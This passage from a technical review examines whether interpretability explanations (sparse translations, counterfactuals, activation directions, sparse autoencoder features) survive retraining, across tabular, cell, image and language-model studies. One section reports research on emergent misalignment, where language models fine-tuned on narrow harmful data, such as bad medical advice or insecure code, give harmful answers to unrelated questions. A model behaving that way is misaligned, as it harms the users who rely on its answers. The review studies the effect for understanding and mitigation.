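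Planting a change also makes correlated features easier to tell apart. In the explanation for housing Groups 0 and 2, the tax rate and access to highways both fall. The planted districts have lower taxes but unchanged highway access, so D′ contains many points in which only one of the two features changed. Training on these points could determine which feature the encoder relies on, a choice that might otherwise be arbitrary. Retraining on D′ could make explanations involving the tax rate more stable than they would be without the planted group. It could also change them, if the original encoder relied on highway access where the new one relies on taxes.

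The heart data have a further problem because they record exercise-induced angina as yes or no. The usual ways of rescaling put the two answers at least 1 apart, so adding about 0.6 gives a copied patient a value that no real patient has. An encoder can pick out such points by that value alone. The first condition apparently allowed this because it required only that the planted points lie approximately within the range of the data.

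A more demanding version of the experiment would choose the feature before anyone looks at the map, plant changes of several sizes, and count the failures. If a planted change doesn't affect the encoder's output, that is a finding about the encoder, but the rules that Plumb and colleagues used would have disqualified the planted group.

### What the retraining changed

Plumb and colleagues attributed the added noise in the explanations to variability in training r′. But they didn't do a run that changed only the seed, so they couldn't rule out the planted points as the cause. They also observed that r′ separated the planted group better, which suggests that the new data did affect the map.

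The grouping may be another source of change. Plumb and colleagues don't say whether they kept the old groups for the new map or drew them again. If they kept them, the experiment tests explanations for fixed groups but not whether an analyst would have found those groups in the new map. If they drew them again, some of the added noise comes from flowers or patients that changed groups. Drawing by hand also involves judgement about points at the edges. The three Iris groups leave out three of the 150 flowers, and someone looking at a different plot might leave out different ones. An analyst who remembers the first map could also unintentionally draw the second set of groups to resemble the first.

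Plumb and colleagues describe a single retrained encoder for each dataset. One success is compatible with a true reappearance rate as low as 0.05. Treating the three datasets as three trials of the same procedure raises the lower bound only to 0.37. Even that bound assumes everyone would agree on what "generally similar" means.

Computing time was probably not the obstacle. Reijnaers and colleagues trained an encoder on the housing data in about 0.1 hours on a laptop processor. Running TGT took 3.7 hours, which covered five runs for each of eleven values of λ. With one run per value, retraining the encoder and generating its explanations would take about 50 minutes, and doing this ten times would take a little over eight hours.

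More seriously, the experiment doesn't include the retina cells. Plumb and colleagues conclude that both the representation learned by scvis and TGT's explanations of it are stable under retraining and under changes to the data. The planted groups support this only for tables with at most a few hundred rows and little more than a dozen features. The retina data has 13,166 genes, which gives an encoder far more ways to replace one feature with another.

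### Training the models again

Two teams replicated the work in 2021, and *ReScience C*, a journal for computational replications, published both papers in the same issue. Reijnaers and colleagues retrained the encoders and describe how the results changed. Verma, Wagemans and colleagues (2021) published their paper under the same title, with its own code.

Reijnaers and colleagues first ran the encoders that Plumb and colleagues had supplied, using a version of the original code updated for newer software. The results were identical to the originals on every dataset. They then retrained all the encoders and searched for all the explanations again with the same updated code. These results were very similar to the originals but not identical. Since the update had not changed the results in the first step, the differences must come from the new encoders, the newly drawn groups or the new runs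 of TGT.

The clearest difference was in the Iris data, where coverage fell from 0.833 to 0.66. Reijnaers and colleagues attribute this to having selected the groups by hand on a slightly different map. The same difference carried over into their results for the data with a planted group. On the other datasets they found only minor differences, which they explain the same way.

Their explanation is reasonable, but they could have tested it more directly by keeping the original groups and calculating coverage on the new map, since both trainings used the same 150 flowers. If coverage had returned to about 0.83, the new groups would have been responsible for the drop. If it had stayed near 0.66, the encoder or the search would have been the more likely cause. Either way, an analyst who retrains the model and draws new groups gets the combined effect of these changes, which was large enough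 to matter here even though the dataset is one of the easiest in machine learning.

The replication partly addresses a gap in the original experiment by including retraining on unmodified data. But coverage measures how well an explanation works on its own map, so whether it falls doesn't show whether the features changed. Reijnaers and colleagues don't report how many features the old and new explanations share. For the overall comparison, they refer readers to plots in two code repositories, so the judgement that the results are very similar again relies on visual inspection.

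They also retrained the encoder for the retina cells, but could replicate the retina results only with the configuration file that Plumb and colleagues had provided. This is the only retraining of the retina model in either paper, and they did not report a score for how many of the 250 genes in each explanation reappeared.

In a separate test, Reijnaers and colleagues rewrote both scvis and TGT from scratch and used k-means to form the groups. Their results on the three small datasets were similar to the original ones or better. On Iris, coverage was 0.94, compared with 0.66 and 0.83 in two other trainings of nearly the same kind of model. The 0.94 isn't strictly comparable, since the new version rescaled the map and kept only the best of five TGT runs. The spread of all five would have shown how much TGT varies on a fixed encoder.

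Reijnaers and colleagues raise another source of variation but don't test it. A variational autoencoder assigns each input a distribution of positions, so if the software draws a position at random, the same flower lands in a slightly different place each time. An analyst could mistake this variation for an effect of retraining. Using the centre of the distribution avoids the problem.

### Other reduction methods

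Reijnaers and colleagues ran the rewritten TGT on maps from other reduction methods as well. One of them was Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along the curved surface on which the data lie. They also added datasets, including measurements of wheat seeds and of glass samples. The table gives correctness and coverage, in that order, for four of the seven methods they tried:

| Method | Housing | Iris | Heart | Seeds | Glass |
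|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| PCA | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.89, 0.89 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.82, 0.82 |
| Isomap | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.58, 0.61 |
| Locally linear embedding | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.51 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.33, 0.45 |

On the housing data, an explanation that works well for an autoencoder has no good equivalent for Isomap. Reijnaers and colleagues think this is because Isomap and locally linear embedding often arrange points along twisted curves, where no single shift can move one group onto another. They suggest letting explanations also multiply each feature by a factor, which would permit explanations such as "if your income were twice as high".

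Their account fits the housing and heart data better than the seeds data, where Isomap scored 0.93 and the autoencoder only 0.40. The score evidently depends both on the method and on which dataset it is paired with. Success on the three datasets that Plumb and colleagues used for their planted groups is therefore a poor guide to how TGT would perform on an autoencoder's map of other data.

The Isomap result on the housing data also shows that consistent explanations can be inaccurate. TGT's short explanations used almost the same features as its longer ones, averaging 0.99 on Plumb and colleagues' similarity score, but even the longest explanation moved only 22% of the points to the right place.

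## Retraining studies on tabular, image and cell data

Plumb et al. and the teams that replicated their work retrained each encoder only once or twice. Other researchers have trained the same kind of model dozens of times, on larger and more varied data. Most of them checked whether clusters, feature rankings or predictions recurred across runs, so their results are only indirect evidence about explanations of the differences between clusters.

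### Clusters and neighbours in tables of data

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen ran the broadest of these tests, covering nine dimension reduction methods, including PCA, t-SNE, UMAP and an autoencoder. They changed the data either by drawing random subsets of 70% of the points or by adding random noise to every feature, and repeated each method 50 times. They then clustered the points on the resulting two-dimensional maps with a hierarchical algorithm, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges them. They gave the algorithm the true number of clusters, which an analyst would rarely know, so clusters may be less stable in practice.

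PCA gave fairly consistent clusters on average. t-SNE and UMAP worked well on RNA measurements from whole tumour samples but poorly on those from single cells, perhaps because single-cell tables contain many zeros.

The autoencoder had the least stable clusters but the most stable neighbours. Gan and colleagues measured neighbour stability by comparing each point's nearest neighbours on two maps, using neighbourhoods that ranged from one point to the whole dataset, and averaging the Jaccard similarities. Most methods scored rather low, even though unrelated maps would still score well above zero because large neighbourhoods overlap by chance. Two random neighbourhoods that each contain a share *p* of the points have a similarity of about p/(2 − p), which averages 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.39, over all sizes.

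The autoencoder's two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because the cluster scores apparently came from 70% subsets and the neighbour scores from added noise. The autoencoder's design may also have contributed to the difference. The encoder's three hidden layers had M/6, M/12 and M/24 units, where M is probably the number of features. The neighbours were especially stable on two datasets with 19 and 13 features, for which the last of these layers would have a single unit. A single unit can only arrange points along a curve, and their rough order on it might survive retraining even if the boundaries between clusters move. The result is therefore weak evidence about an encoder like that of scvis, whose narrowest hidden layer has 32 units.

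Gan and colleagues also compared clusters from different dimensionality reduction methods on the same data, which corresponds to retraining with a new design. Most pairs of methods had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of around 0.5, but the clusters from t-SNE agreed better with those from PCA and UMAP, with ARIs of more than 0.7. Switching methods is therefore likely to move many points to different clusters, which can change the explanations.

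Some clusters were stable but did not match the known classes. On data about species of stingless bees, a clustering algorithm that merges groups by their closest points had an ARI of 0.993 between repeats but only 0.472 with the true species. On a breast cancer dataset, the clusters on every reduced map were moderately stable but had no agreement with the labels. These clusters could reflect a real difference that the labels don't record. But in both cases, an analyst who took stability as a sign that the clusters matched the labelled classes would be wrong.

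### Feature rankings and predictive accuracy

Gan and colleagues also tested classifiers, and these tests address explanation stability more directly. The classes are fixed, and the explanation ranks the features that a classifier uses to tell them apart. The researchers trained each classifier on 100 random subsets and compared the ten highest-ranked features. To score the agreement, they calculated the share of features in common in the top one, the top two and so on up to the top ten, then averaged these shares.

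The same method could be stable on one dataset and unstable on another. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights scored 0.806 on tumour data with 13,244 genes, but 0.224 on another dataset that also had more features than samples. Rankings from neural networks were among the least stable. This may be partly because the classification networks were trained for only two passes through the data.

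Different classifiers also gave different explanations for nearly the same predictions. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap, made the same prediction in 91.7% of cases, but their rankings had an average overlap of 0.34. This resembles the example of encoders A and B, which returned almost the same map but relied on different copies of a feature.

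Gan and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy is not associated with the stability of interpretations. They tested this only for feature rankings, because their accuracy and stability scores for clusters are computed from the same labels. When they plotted stability against accuracy, most of the fitted lines for individual datasets were flat. The lines for individual methods often sloped upwards, and in regression tasks all of them appeared to, but none of these slopes was statistically significant. Each line was fitted to only about a dozen points, and the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so they could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, the results don't justify skipping a stability test when a model predicts well.

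### Features learned from images

In 2021, Sankaran studied retraining in models that learn features from images. For *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, he simulated 10,000 images of tissue, each governed by known properties such as the number, size and clustering of its cells. He computed a disease outcome for each image from the same properties. Three kinds of model then learned features from the images:

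- a convolutional neural network trained to predict the outcome, with 512 features
- a variational autoencoder trained to reconstruct the images, with 64 features
- a model that compares each image with 1,048 small patches cut at random from the training images, and does not train its features at all

He fitted each model 20 times on resampled data. Feature 7 in one run has no relation to feature 7 in the next, so he had to align the runs before comparing them. He first reduced each run's features to a few dimensions with PCA or sparse PCA. He then rotated every run to match the average of all the runs as closely as possible, recomputed the average, and repeated these two steps. The remaining distance from the average measures how unstable the features are as a set.

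Individual features did not recur after retraining, but the space they spanned often did when there was enough training data. With only 15% of the images available for learning features, the results were highly unstable. No model learned a separate feature for each property. Many features tracked the number of cells or the size of one cell type, often mixed with other properties. Depending on the model, some properties, such as the roughness of the cells' spatial pattern, were linked to the learned features only weakly or not at all. An analyst who explained a difference between groups by naming single features would therefore get a different list after each training, even when the models had captured much the same information.

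Sankaran also tested whether the aligned features were consistently useful for predicting the outcome. He fitted a sparse regression to many random halves of the data and recorded how often it selected each feature. A selection curve plots this frequency against penalty strength. If a feature's curves from all 20 trainings lie close together, its usefulness does not depend much on the training run. The curves were closest together for the random-patch model and generally spread out more for later dimensions.

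The random-patch model also had the most stable positions, followed by the autoencoder and then the supervised network. Its stability is unsurprising, because averaging over a thousand random patches leaves little random variation. The most stable features therefore came from the model that learned the least. Those features did help to predict the outcome, but on real images of breast tumours, one version of the model was the only approach that failed to beat a simple count of pixels for each cell type.

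Stability can also vary within one representation. In the tumour images, the autoencoder placed patches with a high ratio of tumour cells to immune cells much more consistently than patches with a low ratio. A single score for the whole map would hide this difference, and an explanation involving a group from the less stable region might not survive retraining even if others do.

These results are encouraging for sparse translations, which survive rotation. But the alignment, like the theorem of Nelson and colleagues, covers only actual inputs, not altered ones.

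### Retinal cells under new seeds

In *Label-free multi-metric pipeline for reproducible clustering of single-cell RNA-seq cell types*, Yousef, Simone and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks, scDHA and scVI (a different model from scvis), with five seeds each. The data were mouse retina cells, including the bipolar cells that Plumb and colleagues explained with TGT. For every number of clusters *k*, they clustered each trained representation and averaged the ARI over all ten pairs of trainings. They accepted a cell population as having subtypes if this average reached 0.8 for some valid *k*.

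Bipolar cells have about 15 known subtypes, while rods, which detect dim light, have no established subtypes. The table compares one scDHA clustering of each population. For the resampling rows, Yousef and colleagues kept the trained representation fixed and repeatedly clustered random samples of the cells.

| Test | Bipolar cells, 16 clusters | Rods, 3 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled cells, mean ARI | 0.97 | 0.88 |
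| Resampled cells, Jaccard similarity of the least stable cluster | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Retrained representation, mean ARI | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The rod clusters would have passed a test that only resampled cells, but they changed much more after retraining, with the smallest ranging from 3,760 to 5,515 cells. The bipolar clusters recurred across seeds, but one cluster of 167 cells was unstable under resampling. This instability barely affects the ARI because the cluster contains only about 2% of the 7,785 cells.

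The rods also show how a pattern can recur without reflecting a cell type. In four of five scVI trainings, the rods split into the same three clusters, with an average ARI of 0.84 at that *k*. Yousef and colleagues rejected the split only because the fifth training did not produce three clusters. In one of the clusters, the median cell had 2.7 times as many detected RNA molecules as in the rest, and genes for ribosomal proteins were among its top markers. This suggests that the model separated cells partly by how well the experiment had measured them. Retraining cannot remove such a pattern, because every training uses the same measurements.

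The seed comparison measures only how well cluster membership agrees, so it doesn't directly show whether the same marker genes would be found again. With an ARI of 0.95, the larger bipolar clusters would probably keep most of the genes in their mean differences. The smallest cluster has fewer than 50 cells, so its gene list could change if a few cells switched clusters. TGT's explanations could change even for the large clusters.

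Other work on cell data measures related kinds of stability. *A latent factor framework to organize regulatory and metabolic programs* repeatedly sampled 80% of the cells and reports an ARI of 0.766 for scVI, compared with 0.586 for a model that combines several types of data. But the combined model's clusters were more specific to known biological pathways, so the more stable representation was less informative by this measure. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* ran large pretrained cell models, including scGPT, with ten seeds. On the task of removing differences between experimental batches, scGPT's scores generally varied more than scVI's. These scores measure task performance, so they provide little evidence about the stability of explanations.

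*Benchmarking clustering, alignment, and integration methods for spatial transcriptomics* compares tools for gene measurements that include each sample's location in the tissue. Ten of the tools set a fixed seed in their own code, so rerunning them gives the same result, which looks like perfect stability. For three neural network tools that don't fix the seed, clustering accuracy varied from seed to seed and had no clear relation to the final training loss, so an analyst can't find the best run by picking the one with the lowest loss.

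### Counterfactual explanations after retraining

Research on classifiers has tested directly whether an explanation from one model works in another. A rejected loan applicant may make the changes an explanation suggests and still be rejected by the lender's retrained model. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black and colleagues measured how often this happens across 100 retrained networks per setting. The table shows the share of explanations that failed after training with a new seed, for three credit datasets and one dataset of seizure recordings.

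| Method | German credit | Taiwanese credit | HELOC (home equity credit) | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest change that alters the prediction | 56% | 72% | 61% | 77% |
| The same, followed by a search for a stable point nearby | 6% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Search restricted to realistic points | 35% | 20% | 15% | 11% |

The highest failure rate for any method was 94%, on the seizure data. Even when Black and colleagues kept the same starting weights and removed only one training point, between 27% and 64% of the closest changes failed on these four datasets.

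Moving the point further past the decision boundary makes an explanation more likely to survive retraining in a linear model, which has only one boundary. A neural network can have another boundary behind the first, so moving further may bring the point closer to that one. In the experiments, the distance from the original point explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates, and no more than 6% on five of the six datasets. The stable explanations did tend to require larger changes, so some extra distance is probably necessary but not sufficient.

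Black and colleagues instead looked for points where the model is confident and its output changes slowly. Their method starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for the point *x* with the largest value of

∫₀¹ σ(tx) dt

Here σ is the model's probability for the desired outcome, and *t* scales the point from all zeros up to its full values. The integral is large if σ is high along much of this line, not just at its end. The theory behind the method covers only retraining of the network's last layer and gives no limit on the failure rate, so the experimental results are the stronger argument for the method.

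Whether an explanation survives also depends on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested eight methods on four datasets. They retrained five networks per dataset in many ways, including with new seeds, resampled data and different architectures, and made small random changes to the trained weights. One method, APΔS, searches for explanations that survive small changes to the weights. On breast cancer data, 94% of its explanations survived such changes, but only 11% survived a new seed. Small weight changes altered 0.95% of the networks' predictions on average, compared with 4.57% for new seeds. Two classifiers may therefore agree on 95% of test cases and still disagree about most explanations, because many methods place the changed point close to the decision boundary.

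For HELOC, the table gives the average share of explanations that survived across all eight kinds of model change, and the average distance from the original point.

| Method | How it chooses the changed point | Survived | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Seeks a close point that alters the prediction | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest neighbour | Takes a nearby real example with the desired outcome | 83.1% | 0.858 |
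| BetaRCE | Requires validity in most of the models expected from retraining, judged from 32 of them | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RobX, balanced | Moves towards a real example whose surroundings get stable predictions | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher standard for stability | 100.0% | 1.367 |

Distance only partly explains whether a change survives retraining, as Black and colleagues found. On wine-quality data, BetaRCE's changes were smaller than those of the nearest-neighbour method (0.528 against 0.719), but more of them survived (97.1% against 82.0%). The strict version of RobX made larger changes, but this barely improved their survival. Survival seems to depend most on whether the point lies in a region where retrained models agree.

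*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses agreement among an ensemble of models to generate explanations. The user sets a minimum for the average probability the models assign to the desired outcome, and a higher minimum moves the explanation further from the decision boundary. Such methods are useful for loan applicants, but if an analyst selects an explanation because it works in several trained models, its survival in another similar model is partly a result of that selection.

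### One shift for a whole group

Unlike these explanations, a sparse translation applies the same change to every point in a group, which could make it more stable. TGT fits the change to the group's average point, so the oddities of individual points largely cancel out. It also aims for the centre of the target group, which leaves more room for error than stopping just past a boundary.

But a shared shift can also fail for the whole group at once. Suppose explanations for 100 points fail half the time, averaged over many retrainings. If each point has its own explanation, about 50 might fail in every retraining. If all the points share one shift, all 100 might fail in half the retrainings and none in the rest. Testing the shift on 100 points in one retrained encoder therefore gives little more information about retraining than testing it on one typical point. Kostrzewa and Zięba similarly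 treat each of the five original networks as one observation, however many explanations they test on it.

The shape of the data may also make a shared shift less likely to survive retraining. Several of the most durable counterfactuals lie at or near real examples, where training constrains every model. A sparse translation can move points out of that region, as in the example of encoders A and B. On the retina cells, an explanation that changes 250 genes leaves the other 12,916 unchanged, including any that usually rise and fall with those 250.

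## Retraining studies on language models

Variables such as gene expression, tax rates and petal widths are defined independently of any model, so explanations that use them can be compared in the same terms before and after retraining. Texts don't come with a similar list of measurements. Researchers who study how a language model treats two sets of texts usually describe the difference using the model's internal activations, or features that a second model has learned from those activations. Retraining can therefore change the terms of an explanation as well as its content.

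### Directions and lists of features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, called an activation, that every layer updates. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each activation has 768 entries. The function that maps a text to its activations at one layer is a representation like *r*, but the groups being compared are usually sets of texts that the analyst picked in advance, such as harmful and harmless answers to the same questions, rather than clusters found in the representation. Retraining therefore can't move a text from one group to the other, as long as the texts stay the same.

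The simplest group-difference explanation is then a **direction**, the average activation on one set minus the average on the other. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, calculate it at a given layer as

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h̄ᵢ,harmful − h̄ᵢ,harmless)

Here h̄ᵢ is the average activation over the tokens of an answer to question *i*, and N is 50. This is the mean difference, applied to activations instead of input features. Unlike a mean difference in genes, it can change after retraining even if the groups stay fixed, because the activations come from the model. A direction also has no verbal description, so analysts interpret it by adding it to the activations, or removing it, and observing how the model's answers change. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may also encode differences in content or style.

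The other kind of explanation requires a **sparse autoencoder**. Unlike the autoencoders in earlier examples, it usually turns its input, an activation vector h, into a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder reconstructs the activation as

ĥ = b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned vector of length 1 and b is a constant. Researchers call each dⱼ, together with its activity zⱼ, a feature, and the whole set of features a dictionary. They name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, often with help from another language model. The group-difference explanation is a list of the features that are more active on one set of texts.

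The two kinds of explanation are closely related. Because the decoder only adds vectors, the difference between the average reconstructions of sets A and B is

Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ,A − z̄ⱼ,B) dⱼ

If the reconstructions are accurate, this sum is close to the direction v, and the list of features splits v into named parts. Retraining only the autoencoder can change this split but not v, while retraining the language model can change both.

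### One misalignment direction or several

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Some language models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets arrive at much the same misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between the directions were mostly above 0.8. According to Haseeb and Tahir, Soligo and colleagues also suppressed harmful behaviour across models.

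Comparing these directions by cosine makes sense because the fine-tuned models share the coordinates of the base model they started from. Two language models trained separately from scratch would not share coordinates, so an analyst would have to align them first.

Li and colleagues tested the claim on a wider range of data. Besides advice, they used a dataset of insecure code and one of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and they rewrote some conversations as programming tasks with the same content. The table gives the cosines between the resulting directions for two models with 32 billion parameters.

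| Model | Training data of the two fine-tunes | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
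| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions agree when both datasets consist of ordinary conversation and mostly disagree when one consists of code. Even with the same medical content, the cosine is only 0.46 after the format changes. Some of this drop could be noise, because changing the format also reduced the rate of harmful answers by 52.5% on average, and a weaker effect is harder to estimate. But noise alone would pull the cosines towards zero, so it wouldn't explain why one pair has a negative cosine at every layer.

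Li and colleagues also tested whether removing one model's misalignment direction from another model's activations would reduce harmful answers, much as the cross-application score tests sparse translations. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave harmful but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The two directions are almost perpendicular, so it was predictable that removing the second would not help, but not that it would raise the rate. Perhaps the insecure-code direction overlaps with something that keeps the medical model's answers harmless. Removing a few random directions would show whether the increase is specific to the insecure-code direction.

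Haseeb and Tahir found more agreement, using datasets that were more similar to each other. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each model, they looked for the attention heads that contribute most to its misalignment direction. Attention heads pass information between tokens. Out of 368 candidates, three heads were in the top five for all three models. Choosing five heads at random for each model would give about 0.001 shared heads on average. In the financial model, replacing the top five heads' output with that of the base model cut the rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while the rate was 55.3% when random heads were replaced. The effect was smaller in the medical model, where the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%.

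The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' output from one fine-tuned model into another, it restored between 59% and 119% of the original heads' effect on the model's preference for harmful answers. These tests used only nine questions. The three models also shared most of their parameters, because fine-tuning froze the base model and trained small additions to it. This sharing makes it more likely that the same heads matter in each model.

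All of these comparisons change the training data, so they don't show how much two directions would differ if only the seed changed. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 0.77 is low or close to the highest value to expect. Loncour and colleagues changed only the seed, but for explanations that score the words in a text. Their seeds controlled the order of the data, which neurons were randomly switched off during training, and the starting weights of the final classification layer. When two classes of sentences differed only in whether they contained "John" or "James", the explanations agreed almost perfectly. On real texts, agreement was higher for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news reports from opinion pieces, possibly because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies. The comparison covers only texts on which all the models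 predicted the same class, so it leaves out the cases where explanations would probably differ most.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and retrained only the sparse autoencoder. They trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

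They matched the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model with an autoencoder of 131,000 features, the share was 30%. With more runs, more features had a partner in at least one other run, but the increase was slow. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still had no partner in any of the other eight.

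A feature without a partner can still have a convincing name. One such feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest match in the other autoencoder was active on single characters or short groups of characters inside longer words. An analyst comparing court documents with other texts could list the first feature after one training run and find no equivalent after the next.

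Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of all activities were more stable than TopK autoencoders, which keep the *k* largest activities and set the rest to zero. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

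### Ninety-six autoencoders on one layer

Gerasimov and colleagues computed their reappearance rates from 96 autoencoders trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each was a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features, at most 64 of which were active on any token. Every run used the same data in the same order, as in the work of Paulo and Belrose.

The mean reappearance rate was about 75%. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable. The mean is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, partly because the standard is looser, since it doesn't use the encoder vectors and allows two features to share a partner. Some papers, including *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), report both kinds of score.

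Reconstructing the activations depended mostly on stable features. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fairer. Removing the unstable features still barely affected the reconstructions and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions of the next token, while removing the smaller number of stable features did much more damage.

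The automatic explanations of stable and unstable features also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable feature was active on words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one on the phrase "so as to". GPT-5 told the two kinds apart from the explanations alone in 88 of 100 cases, where guessing would average 50. An analyst with a single autoencoder could therefore treat a list full of word fragments as a rough warning sign, since it is less likely to reappear after retraining.

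The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the space they spanned did reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions of variation among one autoencoder's unstable features and checked how well those directions accounted for the unstable features of another. The fit was almost as good as in the original autoencoder. But this space is large. Its effective dimension, which measures how many directions the features spread over, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so a good fit across runs is weaker evidence of a shared space than it seems.

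In a second, more convincing test, a simple linear classifier learned to recognise the unstable features of one autoencoder from their decoder vectors, and it recognised those of another about equally well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of the features it labels unstable that really are, was around 0.7. Labelling every feature as unstable would score about 0.2 or less. Unstable features therefore tend to lie in a particular region of the activation space, and that region is similar from run to run.

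To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained on these data found the 80 almost every time, but the features they learned in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. When so many features are crowded into a plane, an autoencoder can describe them almost equally well in several ways, and the seed influences which one it learns. Crowding is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that crowding causes every unstable feature in GPT-2.

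Training for longer didn't solve the problem. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of autoencoder had a larger effect:

| Type | Average active features | Unstable | Stable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| TopK with nested limits | 64 | 2.8% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
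| Learned threshold per feature | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 5.3% | 61.9% | 86.2% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |

The most stable type of autoencoder is also the least accurate. All five rows describe the same layer of the same language model, so the stability of a feature list depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Switching to a more stable type does not show that the difference between two sets of texts is any clearer.

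### A language model with random weights

Automatic explanations can score well even if the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the explanation to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models.

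The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. A random model still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so a feature can track that word. Features from random models tended to be active on only one or a few different tokens, and for such a feature the explanation "active on the word *lion*" can be entirely correct.

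Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison for stability. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same architecture and settings as before. The share of stable features fell sharply, leaving mostly unstable features across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Yet many features still received high-scoring explanations. If an analyst used one of these autoencoders to compare two sets of texts, the resulting list of differences might well have accurate, readable names, but another seed would produce a largely different list.

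In this case, retraining revealed a problem that the explanation scores didn't. The random GPT-2 stayed the same while the autoencoders' seeds changed, so the collapse doesn't come from comparing different random models. Instead, the activations of this untrained network have little influence on which features an autoencoder learns. The test covers only one small architecture, and Heap and colleagues didn't measure stability in the Pythia models, so it is unclear how clearly the test would distinguish larger trained models from random ones.

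### How close a match has to be

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so features that count as a match can still behave differently. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured this difference directly, though in image models. Li removed a feature from the activations, separately removed the matching feature found by another seed's autoencoder, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared distance between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

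Across three settings, 12% to 70% of the matched pairs passed. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random decoder vectors or when the matches were shuffled. These percentages include every feature that met a minimum level of activity, even those whose best match was poor.

A calculation from the same paper shows how loose the usual threshold is. It compares what two features add to the activations, and gives the error as

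1 + r² − 2rcρ

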